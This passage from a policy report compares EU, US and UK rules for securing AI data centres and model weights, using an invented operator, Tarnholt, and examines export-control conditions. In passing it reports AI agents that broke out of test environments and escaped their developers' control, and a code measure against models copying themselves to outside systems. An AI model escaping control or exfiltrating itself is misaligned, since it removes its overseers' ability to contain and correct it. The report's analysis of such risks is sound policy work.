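Point 13.3 of the regulation's annex lists the same four measures in the same order, almost word for word. Article 2 makes the annex binding on Tarnholt. NIS2 covers the systems that a company uses to provide its services, and Tarnholt's are in the accelerator hall, so it can't limit the duty to its head office as it could with a certificate. If an intruder gets in, Article 8 classes the event as a significant incident for a data centre provider. NIS2 then requires Tarnholt to send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification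 within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

The legal version keeps much of the standard's flexibility. It doesn't specify how thick the walls must be or which attackers they should stop, and Tarnholt decides where the perimeters go based on its own risk assessment. Some other requirements apply only "where appropriate", and a company that skips one must write down its reasons. But the regulation improves on the standard in one respect. Article 2 requires the operator to take account of how severe an incident would be, including its "societal and economic impact", whereas ISO/IEC 27001 lets the operator decide whether to count losses to outsiders.

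EUDCA, the European data centre industry's trade association, asked the Commission to align the annex with international standards such as ISO 27001. This would benefit members that already hold the certificate, because they would have less to change. The association also warned that companies renting out data centre space might have to breach confidentiality agreements with their clients to report incidents.

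### What Tarnholt would have to report

The rules depend on whether Tarnholt counts as a data centre provider or a cloud provider. EU law defines a cloud service as on-demand access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources" (reproduced in Springlex, *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities*, 2024). Renting accelerators by the hour fits that definition well. Leasing a customer a whole hall for three years looks more like a data centre service.

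| Event | As a data centre provider | As a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder enters the hall and touches nothing | Report | Report only if another test applies, such as a risk of severe disruption |
| The whole service fails for 20 minutes | Report | Usually no report, because the limit is 30 minutes |
| The service is slow for two hours | Report | Report if it affects more than 5 per cent of EU users or 1 million of them, whichever is fewer |
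| A thief copies a customer's checkpoint | Report | Report |

Both kinds of provider must also report a loss of more than €500,000 if €500,000 is less than 5 per cent of their yearly turnover. An outage of Tarnholt's 20,000 accelerators, at $2.50 an hour each, would cause a loss that large in about half a day.

A separate rule covers stolen trade secrets, but only the provider's own. A customer's model is not Tarnholt's trade secret, so Tarnholt must report the theft of one under the rule on malicious breaches of confidentiality. The reporting deadlines start only once the company is reasonably certain that an incident occurred, so a theft that nobody notices will not be reported.

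### The attackers in the EU's code of practice

The AI Act, unlike NIS2, applies to developers wherever they train their models. Developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. No harmonised standard covers this duty yet, but a code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from more than 1,000 participants and published it in July 2025. Following it does not give a developer the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

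Signatories to the chapter on safety and security commit to protecting their models and infrastructure throughout a model's life. Each must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do. A draft from March 2025 had set a minimum of RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final code still defines security by the attacker, as RAND does, but lets each company judge how capable those attackers are and whether to expect state attackers.

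An appendix lists measures for reaching the goal. A company should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit access to them, run background checks on staff, and pay outsiders to test its defences. Its protections against insiders should include stopping a model from copying itself to outside systems. It may use other measures if they achieve the same goal. The commitment doesn't require a company to protect a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption is reasonable because a thief would gain little.

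Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted the whole security commitment but must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still obey the Act and persuade the Commission that its own measures are adequate.

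The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. Outsiders can check only the signatures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' declarations about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims.

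### The Commission's questions since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said it had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing their models and how they protect the models' physical infrastructure (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests of some kind, according to Borak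 (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. That total gives little indication of how many were asked about security, because more than 30 companies received a separate set of questions on copyright and training data.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as a tool used before formal proceedings. They are not findings that anyone broke the law. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or order a company to take specific measures. Inadequate safeguards can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

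The Commission then turned much of its attention to the break-ins by AI agents. On 9 October it convened its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*). A few days later Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without independently confirming it.

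Virkkunen herself named the two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in November. She said that the Commission was analysing the first replies and had sent both companies more questions on 6 November, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). According to Uuk, the Commission also asked how they had changed their security practices. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

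Some articles, such as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, called this an investigation, but Virkkunen described investigations only as a possible next step. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, and that still appears to be the case.

Any penalty would lead to a dispute over whether the Act applied. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents broke out during tests. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, but some lawyers disagree. A developer whose unreleased model was stolen could claim the same exemption, even if it had signed the code and promised to protect unreleased weights.

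### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

The framework has to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Modification" covers sabotage, which many of the international pledges neglect. But the law names no standard, sets no minimum level of security and doesn't mention power, cooling or the building. A company may remove details from the published version to protect its trade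 secrets or its security, if it explains the removal and keeps the full text for five years.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company commits a violation if it breaks its framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The wording of the framework therefore affects what a court could hold the company to. The frameworks developers published in 2025 differ a great deal in this respect. Meta's, for example, promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

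| Company and date | What it said about security | What an investigator could test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Stops most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders | Whether the defences withstand a simulated criminal attack |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommends RAND levels, partly depending on what other companies do | Little, unless the company adopts a level as its own |
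| Meta, February 2025 | Protects the most dangerous models as far as practicable | Whether better protection was affordable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lists types of security controls, without a RAND level | Whether each control exists and works |
| xAI, August 2025 | Can stop a "motivated non-state actor" | Whether that was true |

Several companies have since revised or added to these texts, partly to comply with SB 53. The table still shows a weakness in disclosure laws, because a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. xAI took more risk by making a bold claim that somebody could prove false.

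### Audits in Illinois from 2028

California relies on its attorney general to discover that a company has broken the company's own framework, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a locked data hall. Illinois has added an audit requirement, due to start in 2028. An auditor could ask to see the records of who accessed stored model checkpoints, which a reader of the published framework cannot do.

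How much the audit requirement adds will depend on what auditors have to check. If they only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company that follows a weak framework will pass. Auditors would also need staff who can test whether defences would stop skilled attackers, and few accountancy firms employ such people. No audit under the requirement has taken place yet, so the requirement can't explain anything developers have achieved so far.

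### Britain's unfinished rules

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gave operators closer contact with officials and more help in an emergency, but imposed no security duties. Cloud providers already had security duties under regulations from 2018, which require them to adopt appropriate measures and take compliance with international standards into account. Those regulations did not cover data centre operators as such.

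The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons debated its principles in January 2026. As introduced, the bill covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. Operators would have to manage their risks, warn the regulator of serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

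A hall of 20,000 accelerators would probably draw more than 20 megawatts, so the bill would cover it even if a developer had built it for its own training runs. This would close the gap that NIS2 leaves for in-house sites. The data centre duties don't appear to be in force yet. They need Parliament's approval and further regulations, which will determine how much of the detail comes from existing standards.

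### Whether private committees end up making law

When a law presumes that companies following a standard comply with its requirements, most companies will in practice follow the standard. Voters can't remove the committee that wrote it, as they could a legislator. Businesses hold many of the committee seats, so critics object that the companies being regulated get to write the rules. The EU's Court of Justice accepted part of this premise in 2016, when it ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it.

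Defenders reply that the Commission decides which standards to request and can refuse to give legal effect to a finished one. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, and companies remain free to comply in another way. The Commission has used its power at least once, when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. The freedom to comply in another way is less useful to a small operator, which may not be able to afford the lawyers and tests needed to defend its method.

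These safeguards also need officials who understand the subject well enough to disagree with the experts, and there are few experts. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, gave advice on which standards the AI Act would need. Cadzow also chairs the ETSI committee that writes standards on AI security. Holding both roles is not improper, but it means the EU gets advice on the need for standards from someone who helps to produce them. The report argued that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 could reduce some AI risks if companies had guidance on applying them. It also acknowledged that its focus on software left out hardware and infrastructure, which are much of what an AI data centre has to protect.

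The objection is weaker when a law copies from a standard. The NIS2 annex started from the work of standards committees, but the Commission chose the wording and is accountable for it, and a committee of member states gave its opinion.

Critics of standards committees rarely mention disclosure laws, which give private companies the most freedom. A developer subject to SB 53 writes its own framework without customers, rivals or foreign delegates taking part. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight, partly to avoid a race to the bottom (Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Shared standards would at least stop each company from setting its own target. But if the leading developers write them alone, outsiders will have less say than they do on the European committee that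 campaigners already criticise.

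## US chip export rules as a way to impose security standards

A security law normally binds only companies that operate or sell in the country that passed it, but chip export rules can reach further. A data centre in Abu Dhabi may have no American customers, but it probably wants accelerators from an American company, and the United States can block their export unless the data centre meets certain conditions. The US government included security measures in such conditions in October 2024, and much stricter ones in January 2025. It dropped the stricter set before anyone had to comply, and formally abolished both in November 2026.

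### How a licence reaches a foreign building

US export law covers goods shipped from the United States and many chips made abroad with American technology. It applies to Nvidia's accelerators even when a Taiwanese factory makes them for a customer in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which buyers need a licence and can attach conditions to it. BIS can do this without the buyer's government signing a treaty or passing a law.

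BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), because it feared that chips would reach China through them. Data centres in those countries then had to wait for a decision on each purchase.

### The 2024 programme for trusted data centres

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed a data centre to be approved once and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The programme was open to sites in any country where these chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Either the operator or its supplier could apply, and BIS expected about ten applications. An operator that was not approved could still apply for ordinary licences.

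The invented company Tarnholt would have had to supply the following information.

| Subject | What BIS wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Building | Security at every location that would hold the chips, such as round-the-clock monitoring |
| Networks | Plans for cybersecurity, logging and incidents, the network's design, and how cloud customers are identified |
| Staff | A personnel security plan, and rules on who may enter the halls or log in |
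| Suppliers | A plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out |
| Customers and partners | Current and likely customers, and links to governments, armed forces and organisations on US restricted lists |
| Use | How much computing power each purpose needs |

BIS set no minimum for any of these. Its introduction to the rule said that the cybersecurity plan should include compliance with "relevant NIST standards", without naming one. The regulation's own list of required information mentions only a cybersecurity plan.

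Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments would review each application. The host government had to give assurances that the chips would be used safely and securely, and the operator had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Twice a year, an approved operator would report its stock of chips, its customers and what they used the chips for. BIS would set any further conditions in a letter to the operator.

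BIS said in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) that the programme would ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity. Outsiders would have struggled to check this, because the standard for each site depended on its application and authorisation letter. No data centre is known to have been approved before the programme ended.

### The security conditions of the AI diffusion rule

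In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier treatment for a small group of allies, and capped the computing power that could go to most other countries. It also split the data centre programme in two. Companies from the United States and the allied countries could seek "universal" status and build in many countries, while others could seek "national" status for a single country.

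Both kinds of company had to meet BIS's security guidelines, which named the documents to follow.

| Document | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls | Apply it in line with FedRAMP High, and add nine named controls |
| FIPS 199, NIST's standard for rating information | Rate advanced model weights and secret training methods "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability |
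| UFC 4-010-05, the Defense Department's building rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets | Follow three named sections |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from the National Security Agency | Follow all its best practices |
| Cybersecurity Performance Goals 1.0, from the cybersecurity agency CISA | Carry out the actions for every goal that the previous document cites |
| CISA's guide to insider threats | Run a programme based on it |
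| NISPOM, the rules for contractors that hold US secrets | Pass a check for Chinese ownership or influence |

A foreign operator had to hire an assessor to attest each year that the operator met the requirements. The assessor had to be recognised by FedRAMP, the US programme for federal cloud services, and to have already certified a service at the High level. The operator itself didn't need FedRAMP approval. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would not have been enough, and the guidelines cite no ISO, ETSI or ITU standard.

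The nine extra controls covered access by job role (AC-3(7)), practical exercises in security training (AT-2(1)), test break-ins at the building (CA-8(3)), blocking listed software (CM-7(4)), limits on who can install software (CM-11(2)), a security operations centre (IR-4(14)), guards at all hours (PE-3(3)), a security budget (PM-3) and security requirements for contractors' staff (PS-7). The list looks hurried, because PS-7 is already in every NIST baseline and the high baseline already replaces CM-7(4) with a stricter rule, which blocks all software that isn't on an approved list.

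Server areas could not have windows. Operators needed either a 24-hour roving patrol or a perimeter alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. People who had worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence services could not have unescorted access, and former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting. Operators had to stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and network equipment, and had to report stolen chips within 30 days.

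The guidelines also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold a model's weights. An operator had to work out how much output each connection needed, and cap it at that rate. If a thief could still extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface there, such as one for sending questions to the model. For a 2-terabyte model, the dividing line is

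2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 0.13 megabytes per second.

The SL5 Task Force proposed a similar limit a year later, but required hardware to enforce it. BIS applied its six-month test to each connection separately, so a thief using four connections, each just under the limit, could take the whole model in about six weeks.

### Withdrawn two days before the first deadline

According to BIS, companies had 120 days to comply with most of the diffusion rule and a year to meet its main requirements on baseline security, AI-specific security and staff. The deadlines were therefore 15 May 2025 and 15 January 2026. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS also promised to rescind it formally and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

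Chip companies and allied governments had protested against the rule. The European Commission had objected that some EU members would get fewer chips than others. BIS said that the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These complaints were mostly about limits on chip supplies, not security details such as windows and background checks, but the security guidelines were part of the same rule and were dropped with it.

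CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the federal code checked in August 2026, still contained the guidelines 15 months after BIS stopped enforcing the rule. A foreign operator that read the code but missed the announcement could have paid for an assessment that BIS no longer wanted.

### The rules since 19 November 2026

The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It rescinds the diffusion rule and removes the data centre programme and the controls on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in a third country.

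| Where the chips are going | What the supplier needs |
|---|---|
| A data centre anywhere that provides more than 12 million units of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country | A licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports the shipment |
| The UAE | A licence, unless the recipient and all users are on an approved list |
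| The other countries already covered, about 40 in all with the UAE | A licence, as before |

The unit is total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. If Tarnholt had 20,000 H100s, it could rent nearly 4 per cent of them to Chinese companies before its suppliers needed a licence under this part of the rule. Splitting the customers between two linked sites wouldn't raise that limit, because BIS adds linked sites together.

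Tarnholt would also have to show its supplier how it checks who owns its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that if Tarnholt refuses, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about a forbidden use. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS will take comments until 19 January, two months after the rule took effect.

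These checks address misuse of compute, which most security standards neglect, but they do much less against theft. The law firms' summaries mention no FedRAMP assessor, no minimum for guards and no protection for stored weights. BIS can still put such terms into an individual licence, but US law generally keeps licence applications and related information confidential.

China is under a different policy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register.

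### G42 and the Emirates

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. American officials had long worried about its links to Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, supported by a binding assurance agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. American newspapers reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment. A year later the two governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI and a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department said G42 had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but didn't list them in its announcement.

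In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a country group it generally reserves for close allies and partners. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that most companies there still need a licence for advanced chips. The exceptions are UAE government agencies, eight American companies (including Microsoft and OpenAI), and G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, until 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS again.

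| Term | What is public | Who checks | What the rule and announcements leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive chips | The approved list | BIS | Why it chose each company |
| Security at G42's sites | That the 2025 authorisation required it | The Commerce Department | The controls, any outside assessor and the results |
| Keeping chips and computing power from China | The UAE's general commitment | Both governments | How often anyone inspects |
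| Renewal | The deadline, and that BIS considers compliance and US interests | BIS, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser | What level of security is enough |

Other UAE companies can apply to join the list, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined". An applicant knows less about the expected security than it would have under the abandoned 2025 guidelines.

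Licence-free access also changes how BIS can enforce security. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, but G42 no longer needs one for the chips its approval covers, so BIS would have to put the conditions into the approval itself and threaten not to renew it. That threat gives BIS considerable power over G42 until April, but less over an operator whose approval has no expiry date.

### Faster than a committee, with fewer voices

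The strongest security reason for export conditions is that they reach operators who would otherwise refuse to adopt a standard. Tarnholt earlier turned down a standard that would have cost it a net $5 million a year, but it would probably comply if it had to do so to get 20,000 accelerators. Conditions also take effect before the chips arrive, when the operator can still change the building. The United States has good reason to care about the security of these machines, since American developers may put their models on them.

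BIS can also act quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. It put the 2024 programme into effect on the day it published the rule. An ISO committee needs years to produce a standard, but its longer review might have caught BIS's oversight that PS-7 was already in the baseline.

In principle, export rules can be enforced more strongly than any voluntary standard, because BIS can inspect sites and stop supplies. But in 2024 it had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and they dealt with all kinds of goods, which is one reason the diffusion rule relied on paid assessors. BIS also can't easily retrieve chips that are already running in another country.

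Host governments can negotiate with the US over its export rules but have no vote on them. Under the 2024 programme, they had to give the US government assurances before their own companies could qualify, and those companies would have had to send American officials lists of their customers and each customer's activities. A government might accept these conditions for a commercial cloud but not for a site that serves its hospitals or army. The 2025 guidelines also required procedures to "prevent seizure of chips", but did not specify whose seizures they covered. If they covered seizures by the host state, an operator would have had to plan to resist its own country's courts or police.

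The 2026 rule puts pressure on governments more openly. When reviewing licences, BIS will consider how well a country controls its exports and cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, and the Commerce Department may propose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

Buyers may turn to other suppliers. Suppose Tarnholt would earn $60 million a year with American chips and $20 million with the best alternative, perhaps from Huawei. It would accept US conditions with a net cost of up to $40 million. If better Chinese chips raised its earnings from the alternative to $56 million, Tarnholt would refuse even the standard that costs it $5 million. Strict conditions also encourage customers to invest in the alternative, which makes later conditions harder to impose. For now, Chinese manufacturers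 struggle to make enough advanced chips for their own market. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself break US export rules.

### Work that outlasts the rule

The diffusion rule shows how little protection an operator has against a change of policy. A large data centre takes years to plan and build. An operator that began planning one in late 2024 would have faced a flexible application, then a detailed list of controls, then 18 months without a settled replacement, and finally a rule mainly about customers. No operator ever reached the diffusion rule's deadline, so what happened isn't evidence that its security conditions were too strict or that operators would have refused them.

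Even without an election, the security conditions in the 2024 programme could have lapsed, because they ended for any chip whose licence requirement BIS later dropped. A decision to allow more chip sales could therefore have reduced security at sites already running, although the model weights there would have been as valuable as before.

After a few such changes, a sensible operator waits until the last month before spending money, and the companies that waited in May 2025 were right to do so. This delay is a serious problem for security measures that take years to build. Consensus standards change more slowly, and no single government can cancel ISO/IEC 27001, but the standard alone doesn't oblige Tarnholt to do anything.

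An export rule could reduce the problem by relying on standards that other buyers also want. Most of Tarnholt's work on SP 800-53 would still help it win customers after the rule ended, because companies and governments outside the export system use the catalogue. It would have more trouble finding customers for a data hall built to three sections of a Pentagon manual.
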